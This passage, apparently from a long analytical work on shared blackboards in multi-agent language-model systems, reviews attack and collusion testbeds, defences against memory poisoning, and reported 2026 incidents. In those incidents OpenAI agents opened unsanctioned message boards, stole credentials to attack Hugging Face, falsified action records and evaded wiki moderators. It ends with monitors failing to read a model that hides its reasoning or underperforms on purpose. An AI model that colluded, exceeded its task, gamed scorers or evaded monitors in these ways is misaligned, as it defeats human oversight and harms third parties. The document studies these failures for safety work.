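Hudlicka and Lesser's program could identify a missing action because the designers had specified that an action must come between a goal and a new track. Teams of language-model agents rarely have such a specification. An agent might find the same fact on any of several websites, in any order, and its instructions describe its role without listing what each message must contain, so whoever reads the log has to decide what a competent agent would have done at each step. The experts' labels record these decisions, and researchers score the automated methods against those labels.

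Knowing the right answer to the team's question helps somewhat in finding the step that caused the failure. It raised the step-by-step method's accuracy from 15.3% to 25.5% on the assembled teams. On Magentic-One, accuracy fell from 8.8% to 7.0%, a difference of about one run, although Zhang and colleagues state that the answer helped in all cases. The right answer shows that the team failed, but not where it should have acted differently. It is also usually available only in tests, because people give agents questions whose answers they do not yet know.

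Designers can restore part of the missing model by writing down what must be true at certain points. *The Ineliminable Anchor* suggests three places for such checks: the instructions given to each agent, the handoffs between agents, and the conditions for accepting the final result. For instance, a rule might require a search agent to include the sentence where it found each number. A program could then identify the first handoff that broke the rule. It would still miss a wrong number that the agent had copied accurately from an unreliable page.

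An overseer can also test whether a message caused the failure by correcting it and running the team again from that point. As with LbMAS's control unit, this takes many runs with and without the change, since the team might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. Suppose 14 of 20 corrected runs succeed. The message probably mattered little if 12 of 20 uncorrected runs also succeed, and a great deal if only 2 do. Every run must start from the same situation, so the record must include each agent's private memory and the web pages and files it used, as well as the messages on the board.

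## Terrarium: testing attacks on a shared blackboard

Terrarium, a testbed for teams of language-model agents, lets researchers cause a failure on purpose, so they know where it began and can measure the damage. In Who&When, by contrast, the experts who labelled the failed runs had to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues built Terrarium around blackboards so that they could observe and configure all the agents' communication in one place (*Revisiting the Blackboard for Multi-Agent Safety, Privacy, and Security Studies*, 2025). They compare it to Wireshark, a program engineers use to inspect network traffic.

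### Boards, phases and scores

Terrarium's boards are append-only, so an agent can add a message but cannot change or delete one. The program saves a copy of every board after the agents' turns. It also saves the agents' prompts, tool calls and intermediate reasoning, so a researcher can see some of the private state that isn't on the boards.

The agents do not all share one board. Each task has a joint score, which is a sum of smaller terms:

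F(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here x stands for all the agents' choices together, and each term depends on only a few of those choices. The program builds a graph that connects agents whose choices affect the same term, and uses it to decide which agents share a board. Agents whose choices never affect the same term may have no board in common.

In the planning phase, agents read their boards and post messages, but they cannot act on their plans. In the action phase, they make their final choices. The program enforces this separation by giving the agents different tools in each phase. An overseer could inspect the plans between the two phases, although nothing forces the agents to follow those plans.

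The team tested its attacks on a meeting-scheduling task. Ten agents have to place 15 meetings, each with up to four attendees, in ten one-hour slots. Each agent knows which slots it prefers, and organisers have to ask the others. A schedule earns a point for every attendee who prefers the chosen slot, and more points for attendees who can actually be there, given their other meetings and the travel time between buildings. The team searched for the best and worst possible totals and converted each result to a scale from 0 to 100:

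score = 100 × (points earned − fewest possible) / (most possible − fewest possible)

If the worst possible schedule would earn 20 points and the best 70 (invented numbers), a schedule with 60 points scores 80 out of 100. This fixed scale lets researchers measure an attack's effect without judging whether the conversation looked suspicious.

### Leaks and overload

The team tested attacks on confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three properties that security engineers usually try to protect. In the confidentiality test, one agent tried to get a second to disclose personal information that a third had shared earlier. The second agent disclosed it, even though the team had told it to keep the information private. A language model compared the disclosures with the original information and rated them 100% accurate.

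In an example on the project's website, three agents act for Alice, Bob and Charlie. Charlie's agent says it needs to know about other people's meetings to choose a slot. Bob's agent replies with Alice's preferred times and the building where she has a meeting. Bob's agent has a plausible reason to help, because the task depends on agents sharing their preferences. A rule against sharing any preferences would prevent the leak but also make it hard to schedule a meeting.

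To attack availability, the team filled the boards with more text than the models could process. This caused an error in all 30 runs and cost only a fraction of what the scheduling task cost. LbMAS would have a similar weakness because each of its agents receives the whole board as its prompt. Limiting how much each agent can post would be an obvious precaution, but it would also cut off long messages that the other agents need.

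### A large claim and a small effect

To test integrity, Terrarium measured how far false or misleading messages lowered the agents' joint score. One of the agents was adversarial in one test, while in the others an outsider inserted poisoned messages into the agents' communication.

| Condition | Joint score |
|---|---|
| No attack | 81.8 ± 9.0 |
| One adversarial agent | 81.7 ± 9.6 |
| One poisoned message | 80.8 ± 7.8 |
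| Two poisoned messages | 80.6 ± 8.9 |
| Three poisoned messages | 79.1 ± 5.4 |

The paper says that a single adversarial agent is enough to misalign the entire system, but in its own results that agent lowered the score by only 0.1 points. The paper also acknowledges that none of the losses was significant. If the ± figures are standard deviations over 30 runs, the standard error of the largest difference, 2.7 points, is:

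√(9.0² / 30 + 5.4² / 30) ≈ 1.9

A difference of 1.4 standard errors could easily be due to chance. The team used the same 30 starting configurations in each condition, so comparing the runs in pairs might have revealed a smaller effect, but the paper gives only averages.

The choice of model affected the score more than any of these attacks did. Without an attack, GPT-4.1 scored 83.1, GPT-4.1-mini 81.8 and GPT-4.1-nano 72.8. The team ran the attacks only on GPT-4.1-mini, so the results do not show whether a stronger model would keep a secret or ignore a false message. The team left out runs in which agents failed to make all their choices. If it did the same for the attacked runs, the averages exclude any case where an attack stopped the agents from finishing.

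The joint score may also miss harm to individuals. If an adversary moves a meeting from a time that suits Alice to one that suits the adversary's owner, Alice loses a point and the owner gains one, so the total stays the same.

### The follow-up study

In a follow-up, *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), all six Terrarium researchers and two new colleagues used the testbed to study collusion, mostly between two or more agents. They tested 19 models in their main experiment.

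One of their experiments helps explain the small effect in the first paper. In the meeting task, several adversaries repeated the same false claim that a particular agent was unavailable all week. Adding adversaries made the other agents believe the claim more, but the joint score was affected less. An attack can therefore deceive agents without damaging the schedule much.

Agents that controlled something important could do more harm. In a hospital task, departments schedule patients and one agent distributes scarce supplies. The researchers measured regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best possible one. Regret was 0.04 to 0.09 when the agents behaved normally and 0.16 to 0.30 when a group that included the supply agent tried to sabotage the hospitals. Some insiders can therefore do substantial damage, but the saboteurs acted as a group, so this result does not support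 the claim about a single agent.

Nakamura and colleagues also gave two ordinary agents a private board, without telling them to collude. They used two measures:

- A language model read the messages and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5.
- Coalition advantage compared how many points the two agents and the others missed by not making their best available choices. If the others missed six points on average and the pair missed two, the advantage was 4.

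Across the 19 models, the private board raised the average collusion rating by 0.51 (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but its interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not show that the pair gained anything. The advantage increased in 11 of the 19 models, close to the half expected by chance. GPT-4.1-mini showed a significant gain over 50 runs, but the researchers had picked it for the longer test because its earlier result was high.

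According to the paper's abstract, most models show a propensity to collude when they have a secret channel. The agents' actions don support so strong a claim, and even their messages can be innocent. In one of the paper's examples of unprompted collusion, an agent names the task it wants and suggests that the two agents avoid duplicating work, which most readers would call good teamwork if it were posted on a public board.

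### Proving who wrote an entry

An agent that relies on a message needs to know who sent it. In the sample blackboard code in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the author's name is ordinary text attached to the entry, so it does not prove who wrote the entry. *Agents of Chaos* documents eleven case studies of agents in realistic settings and lists identity spoofing among the weaknesses found.

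With authenticated authorship, each agent has its own secret key, and the program that runs the board uses it to verify the author before accepting an entry. This could expose an outsider who posts under an agent's name. If the program also stores each agent's real role, it could help with a tactic from the collusion study, in which an agent claims to be the organiser so that others will follow its advice. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) goes further, proposing to tie an entry's authority to its origin.

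Authentication would not have stopped Terrarium's adversarial agent, because it was a genuine member of the team. Neither Terrarium study measured how much authentication would help against outsiders. Authentication also reduces privacy when an agent acts for a particular person, because a verified name on every entry creates a lasting record of what the agent disclosed and to whom.

### Write permissions and source tracking

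*SMSR* (2026), a paper on poisoned memory, explains why write permissions are difficult to set. Agents become more useful by saving what they learn, but an attacker can plant false information by the same route. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) notes that automatic summarisers, administrators and synchronisation services may also be able to write to an agent's stored files, so permissions have to cover them.

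Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, combine permissions with source tracking, which records where an entry came from and how it spread. Their program checks an entry when an agent writes it, when an agent retrieves it, when it moves from private to shared memory, and when another agent reuses it. Three of these checks use a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk = 0.24 × source + 0.20 × history + six other weighted signals

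The other signals include instructions in the text and the trust placed in the agent that produced it. An entry cannot enter an agent's prompt if its risk is 0.48 or more, and it cannot enter shared memory if its risk is 0.34 or more. The limit is stricter for shared memory because a shared entry can affect agents that the attacker never contacted.

The rules can stop an entry whose wording looks harmless. Information from an external source scores 0.85 for source, and four signs that it has already passed between components give it 0.72 for history. These two signals alone contribute 0.24 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.72 ≈ 0.35, just enough to keep the entry private. An entry also inherits part of the risk of any untrusted entry it came from.

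Xiong and colleagues tested whether the extra checks helped by comparing the full program with a version that used the same risk score but filtered entries only at retrieval. In a test where agents chose actions in software applications, the full program raised the rate of successful defence from 65.0% to 88.4%, and the rate of damage from retrieved entries fell from 21.6% to 0.1%. This is good evidence for checking entries before they spread, because the comparison changes where the checks happen and keeps the risk score the same.

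The results may be better than an ordinary user could expect. After each task, an evaluator with the right answers reported to the program whether the agents had succeeded. Also, most of the attackers did not know about the defence. The risk score relies partly on fixed lists of suspicious phrases, which an informed attacker might avoid.

The defence can also hold back correct information. After each task, the program raises the trust in every entry the agents used by 0.03 if they succeeded and lowers it by 0.05 if they failed. By this rule alone, an entry loses trust over time if agents fail more than 37.5% of the tasks in which they use it, even if the entry is correct and the failures had other causes. Information that agents need for the hardest tasks could therefore gradually lose trust.

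### Separate boards, monitors and shared facts

Separate boards limit who can read a message, but they would not have prevented the leak in the website's example, because Bob's agent already knew Alice's times and repeated them. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) points out that access control and filtering offer no formal guarantee against leaks that build up as information passes through several agents. In *Does Safety Molt?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa found that privacy violations nearly doubled when they moved models from isolated tests to longer social exchanges, and that leaks spread from agent to agent.

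Splitting the boards to protect privacy also makes it harder for agents to check one another's claims, so false information may survive more easily. In another test in the collusion study, each adversary spread a false claim about a different agent. Few agents believed these claims in networks where any two agents were at most two links apart. The researchers attribute this to agents checking claims with nearby neighbours.

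An overseer can also monitor the private boards. Nakamura and colleagues told two agents to collude and had a language model read their private messages and report any coordination on the public board. Over 40 paired runs, this reduced the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42. The confidence interval for the reduction is wide, from 0.71 to 6.06, but excludes zero. The monitor removes the agents' privacy. The researchers also told it to flag any private agreement about who would take which task, so it would report even two agents that were only trying to avoid duplicate work.

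Monitors that judge one action at a time may miss collusion. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found that such monitors cut a compromised agent's success rate by 60 percentage points in a coding task but gave no measurable protection against colluding agents. None of the four defences tested worked against every kind of attack.

False claims are easier to stop when agents can look up the truth. In a further test, the Colosseum researchers gave every agent an unalterable record of when the victim of a false claim was available. Agents had accepted the claim in eight of 40 runs without the record, but never did with it, although the adversaries sent about as many messages as before. This defence requires a trustworthy source, such as a calendar, so it cannot settle disputed judgements. It also revealed the victim's availability to every agent, which is the kind of information that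 Bob's agent should have kept private.

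## Message boards AI agents used without permission in 2026

The coding agents at Thoughtworks began to coordinate through a repository after engineers told them to share their work. In 2026, other agents set up message boards without being told to, in places where nobody meant them to communicate. One group used a store of software packages inside OpenAI as its message board and later attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Another group, which also appears to have come from OpenAI, filled a German programmers' wiki with messages.

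### Messages in directory names

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, but they could all install software from the same internal package store, Artifactory.

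Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help by creating a directory in this store named "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI let them examine its records on its premises for six days.

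Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They began each one with "zz", probably because their usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put their messages at the top. The Hubble telescope's OPUS system had also used names in an ordinary directory as its blackboard, but its designers had chosen the code and knew which programs would use it.

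In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI traces its agents' behaviour to earlier training runs in May, when an agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI thinks they did this because training with an official collaboration tool had taught the models that working with other agents was useful.

Most of the agents came to the July board because they were stuck. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198.

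### What the agents posted

About 1,200 agents used the main board between 8 July and the end of 13 July, and they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Wijk and colleagues sorted the entries with search patterns:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information and ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

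A directory name can hold little text, so the agents split their 5,161 files into pieces that took up almost a million entries. Another 75,000 entries matched none of the sorting patterns, and most of them were probably also pieces of files.

### How tasks and findings spread

The agents assigned work to each other without a scheduler. About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same impossible task as the first and a much larger budget. The first agent sent it a file of notes, and the second became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board, and agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that led back to this organiser.

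The agents also made up rules for shared work. They used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal, and shared items had owners. When a file that one team needed disappeared and its owner did not reply, a teammate announced a countdown, received no veto and uploaded a backup. The owner later thanked the teammate. But nothing enforced these rules. Another agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

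As the board grew, the full list of entries became too long to use comfortably. One agent opened a personal mailbox on 9 July, but it received no messages. Another agent seems to have had the same idea independently about five hours later, and this time the practice spread. Wijk and colleagues count 19,504 messages that used mailboxes.

Agents spread useful warnings quickly. One agent volunteered for a test that might crash it and never reported back, and within ten minutes others were telling everyone not to repeat the test. Agents also spread mistakes, since messages had no credibility ratings. After two waves of unexplained restarts, an agent predicted a third and persuaded others to hurry their plans, but the restarts did not come when predicted.

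On 13 July, an agent admitted that it had accidentally posted under another agent's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign important messages with cryptographic keys, a kind of protection that Terrarium's tests had lacked. At least 19 agents posted keys, and together they sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the same agent, but nothing tied an agent's first key to a verified identity. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

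### The attack and its motive

On the morning of 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. Early the next day, the same agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing to join in. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. By that afternoon, roughly 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack.

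The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym's automated scorer worked. By then the agents had a general way to produce the flags, but they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained by the wrong route. OpenAI had not set up such a check. The first agent had passed this false belief to the organiser with its notes, and much of the board's work was based on it.

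Wijk and colleagues had a language model label the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. By its labels, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The main motive was the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate, since a record of someone else's run could help with either. The scorer still fits the circumstances better as the main motive, because agents that could already produce their flags had less reason to steal answers.

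Many agents noted in their private reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that called the attack malicious and did not take part.

### The German wiki

The second board became publicly known on 4 September. Reuters reports that Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, searched the internet for unauthorised agent activity in late August. They found it on DseWiki, a little-used, publicly editable German-language site for programmers.

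According to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026), agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages on the wiki in six weeks. Reuters reports more than 15,000 edits, and Fortune (2026) says the activity lasted about two months. The durations may differ because they are counted from different starting dates. tbreak (2026) reports that the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May but did not succeed until 24 May. The last edits came on 1 and 2 July, 39 days after the first successful edit and 52 days after the first attempt.

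The agents shared test answers, ways around their restrictions and ideas for impersonating the site's moderators. The programmer Simon Willison infers from their messages that their tasks had a time limit, which would have made shared answers valuable. The wiki's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, according to Business Today (2026), and began deleting pages. On 19 June, the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ". Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from the brief return in July. Willison guesses that OpenAI had shut the agents down.

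### Who ran the wiki agents

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents built the Artifactory board and attacked Hugging Face. The evidence linking the wiki posts to OpenAI is less direct. About half of the account names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. Much of the traffic came through Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI and many other companies use. The researchers say that OpenAI employees visited the wiki repeatedly after the posting began, which is harder to explain if the agents had no connection to the company.

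OpenAI's spokesperson told Reuters that the activity in Germany was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in a report on it. The company also objected to the word "hacking" and said it had not seen the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*. In these replies, OpenAI neither denied nor plainly confirmed that the agents were its own. The claim that OpenAI had known for weeks comes from unnamed sources, according to Techzine's *OpenAI agents turned a German wiki into a secret message board*. *Incident 1668* fairly describes the agents as "apparently linked" to OpenAI.

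The number of names may differ from the number of agents, because an agent can use several names and several agents can share one. Wijk and colleagues could match names to individual agents on the Artifactory board because they had OpenAI's internal records, which the wiki researchers lacked.

There may be more boards like these. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the wiki data to his own agent and told it to search for the same odd names and repeated phrases. Within hours of the report's release, he was sharing other sites that contained agent posts.

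### Compared with a designed blackboard

| | Hearsay-II | Artifactory board | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could write | Modules the designers had installed | Any agent that could install packages | Anyone on the internet |
| What ordered the work | A scheduler | Assignments that agents gave one another | No scheduler |
| Format of entries | Set by the designers | Invented by the agents | Ordinary wiki pages |
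| Who was watching | The designers, through display programs | Nobody assigned to read it | The site's moderator |

The Artifactory board had no scheduler, which mattered most for control. In Hearsay-II or BB1, an overseer could hold back a queued action. On the Artifactory board, an agent could read a message and act on it at once, so an overseer would have had to stop the agents or close the board. Removing the organiser might not have been enough, because it was not a main coordinator of the Hugging Face attack and other agents took that role as the attack grew.

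On 6 July, OpenAI replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy for security reasons, which erased the messages the agents had left there. Two days later, agents in the next round of tests had a new board running.

### What investigators could reconstruct

Wijk and colleagues had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents, which included the agents' private reasoning. By tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them, they could follow an assignment from one agent to the next, determine when the use of mailboxes spread, and identify who had posted the credentials. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the agent action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had produced well over 95% of the board's traffic.

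The messages on the board were made of English words, but a person often could not tell what they meant from the entry alone. Researchers examining the board first took "PHASEONE" for a project stage and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. They would have learned much less from the board without the transcripts. The agents seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar tasks.

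Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These helpers made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it submitted malicious code under a harmless description. A second helper, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission. Having a complete record did not ensure that it was interpreted correctly, as with the attempts to assign blame from logs in Who&When.

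Several questions remain open:

- A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended them but do not know which.
- At least 96 transcripts contain actions that agents had falsified. All the cases found were obvious small tests, but a more skilful falsification might have escaped notice.
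- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that ran it. They could have changed old messages, though Wijk and colleagues think this unlikely.
- The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer, so it is unclear how far their cooperation helped them and how far it distracted them.

OpenAI also chose the period under investigation and could remove confidential details from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. The wiki researchers worked without such limits but had only public information. They could not see the agents' instructions or reasoning, and the moderator had already deleted many of the messages.

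### Why a readable record was not oversight

OpenAI staff had seen signs of these boards well before July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed some and failed to act on others. Its own technical report gives the dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board |
| 27 June | Responders to a security alert find agents using Artifactory as a message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
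| 4–6 July | Agents overload Artifactory, and OpenAI replaces it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents start the new boards |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests and disable 311 repositories used for messages |

Responders knew about the board in June, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realize that it existed or how significant it was. The company intervened on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

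The stolen credentials appeared on the board about 19 hours before the first agent extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Someone who read that message live and understood it would have had time to stop the tests and warn the company. But at ten seconds each, the 63,000 or so ordinary messages would have taken one person 175 hours to read, and the board filled up in about 120. An overseer would have needed both software to pick out the important messages and the authority to act on them.

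The wiki's moderator was reading the messages while the agents were active and could delete them, but had no power over the agents. Whoever ran the agents could have stopped them. If that was OpenAI, and its employees were visiting the site as the researchers claim, the company could both read the messages and stop the agents. The published evidence does not show what those employees understood or reported.

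### What OpenAI changed

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment where the agents had run and stopped all use of the internal model that had done most of the damage. It also plans to strengthen monitoring and alerts on its research systems, make its incident response more centralised, and monitor the models' chains of thought, the text they write while reasoning.

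Reading that text would probably have helped in July, because the agents wrote openly about cheating and going beyond their task. At least 20% of those studied showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not look at it. Agents that expected a monitor to read their reasoning might write it differently.

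OpenAI also tested a safeguard from its products, in which a second model reviews risky actions before they happen. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI already knew that these runs were harmful, so the experiments do not show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise among tens of thousands of ordinary runs. A flag also helps only if someone acts on it, and the people who received the alert of 27 June decided to let the test continue.

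## What shared stores reveal and what they let an overseer change

The table compares eight systems, from Hearsay-II to the Artifactory message board of 2026. HARPY, a single network with no shared store, is a useful contrast because people could still read it.

| System | Who fixed the vocabulary | What stays private | Who may write | What chooses the next step | What an overseer could alter | Did anyone test the effect? |
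|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Designers | Word candidates, pronunciation data, the queue of actions | Installed modules | Scheduler | Search goals, which modules run | Yes, for search goals |
| HARPY | Designers | Nothing, though its sound templates are hard to read | The compiler, in advance | Fixed left-to-right search | The search margin, or the rules after recompiling | Developers tuned the margin by trial |
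| BB1 | Programmers | How each module reaches its result | Domain and control modules | Scheduler, using the plan | The plan and the queue | Not in the published run |
| Claude's residual stream | Training, with labels added later to a small part | Each layer's calculations | Every layer | Fixed order of layers | Concepts in the J-space | Yes, by swapping and removing them |
| LbMAS | Nobody (free text) | Debates in private areas | All agents, and one may delete | A language model | Messages | Not for single messages |
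| ARIADNE | Designers | Each model's internal processing | Five agents, in assigned parts | A formula and a random draw | The problem model, strategies and rewards | Only for the formula |
| Terrarium | Nobody (free text) | The agents' reasoning, which the testbed records | Agents on that board, by adding only | Two fixed phases | Messages, and who shares a board | Yes, with false messages |
| Artifactory board | The agents | The agents' reasoning | Any agent that could install packages | Assignments between agents | The whole board, or the agents' runs | Agents started a new board after a wipe |

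The most careful tests of editing come from Claude's residual stream, which is the hardest of these stores to read. Researchers can run the model twice from the same state, changing only one thing between runs. Boards that hold plain English are easy to edit, but hardly anyone has measured what happens when a person corrects a message.

### The case for separate roles

Eric Drexler argues in *The Open Agency Model* (2023) that dividing a large task among separate systems makes AI easier to oversee. He contrasts this with a single agent whose internal goals and plans people may be unable to interpret. In what he calls an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticise and compare them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps with schedules and budgets. Independent monitoring then guides changes to the plan.

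Drexler argues that plans can be readable because they have to pass from one system to another. Whatever carries out a plan must be able to interpret it, so the plan cannot exist only as activations inside the planner. He says that people may be able to interpret it too, "with caveats", and that critics can reject plans that come with poor explanations. The systems are divided by role, not ability, so one very capable model could fill all the roles.

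*Role Architectures* applies the idea to language models. Making a model behave well in every situation seems very difficult, but if developers give it one role, short tasks and a fixed set of inputs and actions, they only have to make it behave acceptably in that role.

BB1 fits this argument best because its plan was kept outside the modules that carried it out, and its scheduler used the same entries a person could read. ARIADNE also fits, since it separates the agents that propose strategies from those that write and test code.

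Hearsay-II supports the argument less clearly. Its modules were easy to replace, but the team moved much of the modules' work off the blackboard to save time. Drexler says that merging the roles into one opaque process would only seem simpler, but Hearsay-II's gain in speed was real. Developers of an open agency might also be tempted to move work out of the shared store for speed, and Drexler's essay reports no experiment on how readable the system would remain if they did.

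### The case that interaction adds new behaviour

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give reasons to doubt that a group is as safe as its members. They call a group's behaviour emergent if no member shows it when viewed alone. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could, and treating the mound as the colony's goal helps to predict what the colony will do. An overseer who examined the termites one at a time would miss both the ability and the goal.

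Members can also be dangerous when they combine different abilities. Hammond and colleagues distinguish this from emergence and describe an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model with few safeguards each did part of a harmful programming task. Each model alone succeeded less than 3% of the time, but together they succeeded 43% of the time, a risk that safety tests of either model alone would have missed.

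Hammond and colleagues also question the checks between modules. An open agency needs critics that do not help the planners deceive people, so collusion between critics and planners would defeat its purpose. Some researchers, including Drexler, argue that developers can prevent collusion by restricting the modules' communication, training data and objectives. Hammond and colleagues reply that very few studies have tested whether such designs withstand collusion. The later Colosseum experiments add a little evidence. Two agents' messages looked more collusive when they had a private board, but the pair gained no measurable advantage.

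In February 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. The Artifactory board is now a candidate, because its agents organised shared work without being told to. The attack on Hugging Face is weaker evidence of emergence, because one agent found both the credentials and the way to extract data, and the group mainly added scale.

The Artifactory agents do not refute Drexler's proposal either, because OpenAI had intended each to work alone, and they had none of the separate roles, critics or budgets for joint work that he recommends. Thoughtworks' coding agents are a closer test because they had different jobs. They too began to coordinate through a channel nobody had designed, though in their case it was useful. Separate roles make a system easier to inspect only if the overseer knows about every channel between the agents.

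### Does written reasoning show what drives a model?

Besides the messages they send as agents, most recent language models write a chain of thought before they act. Investigators needed those chains to make sense of the Artifactory board. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such text can be informative.

A model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. As a transformer produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can return to an early layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. Suppose a problem needs 200 steps, each depending on the one before, and the model can do at most 60 such steps in one pass. It then needs at least four passes and has to write something down between them. The chain of thought works like a blackboard on which one module leaves notes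 for itself.

The other reason is that models often write out reasoning from habit, even when they could have done it silently. This habit can expose misbehaviour, but it offers less assurance because training could remove it.

Neither reason guarantees that people can understand the text. A model could give ordinary words private meanings, although training on human writing makes this less likely. It could also write down only the harmless part of its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues suggest altering a chain of thought and checking whether the final answer changes. If it rarely does, the text may not be the reasoning that produced the answer. An overseer can use the same test to check whether a blackboard entry affects what the system does.

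*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes two measures that are easy to score with a language model. Legibility is how easily a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is how much of the reasoning needed for the answer appears in the text. Several leading models scored well under ordinary conditions, but the tests included no incentive to hide reasoning. A model could score well on both measures by writing a clear, complete argument for an answer it had already reached.

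### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Less than a year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a substantial decrease in how much its new model's chain of thought reveals. In OpenAI's tests, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint influenced Astra's answer. The monitor sees Astra's chain of thought, its actions and outputs, or both.

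The score depends on how often the monitor detects the behaviour and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent:

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that flags 80% of the runs it should catch and correctly passes 90% of the others scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flagged every run would score 0, because it would never pass a run that should be passed.

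Monitors that read only the chain of thought scored lower on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most lengths of reasoning. This was mostly because Astra wrote less, sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more, but did not always close. In one test with health questions, a planted change shifted Astra's answers, while the reasons in its chain of thought looked independent of the change. An overseer could have fully understood those reasons and still not known what had influenced the answer.

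Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with Sol. This is not entirely reassuring, since in one test Astra's score was higher only because it was worse at hiding leaked information. Monitors with access to everything still did worse on Astra at most lengths.

Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning far better than earlier models. OpenAI asked models ordinary questions and added an instruction about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In reasoning chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except a history question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered the question correctly. The description was easy to read but had no apparent connection with the answer.

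Astra sometimes left things out without being told to hide them. In one test, it wrote less after OpenAI told it that a monitor would read its chain of thought. When testers asked it to evade monitors, it sometimes succeeded, even against parts of OpenAI's internal monitoring. Monitors with access to its actions as well were much better at catching sabotage, but often could not distinguish deliberate underperformance from genuine failure.

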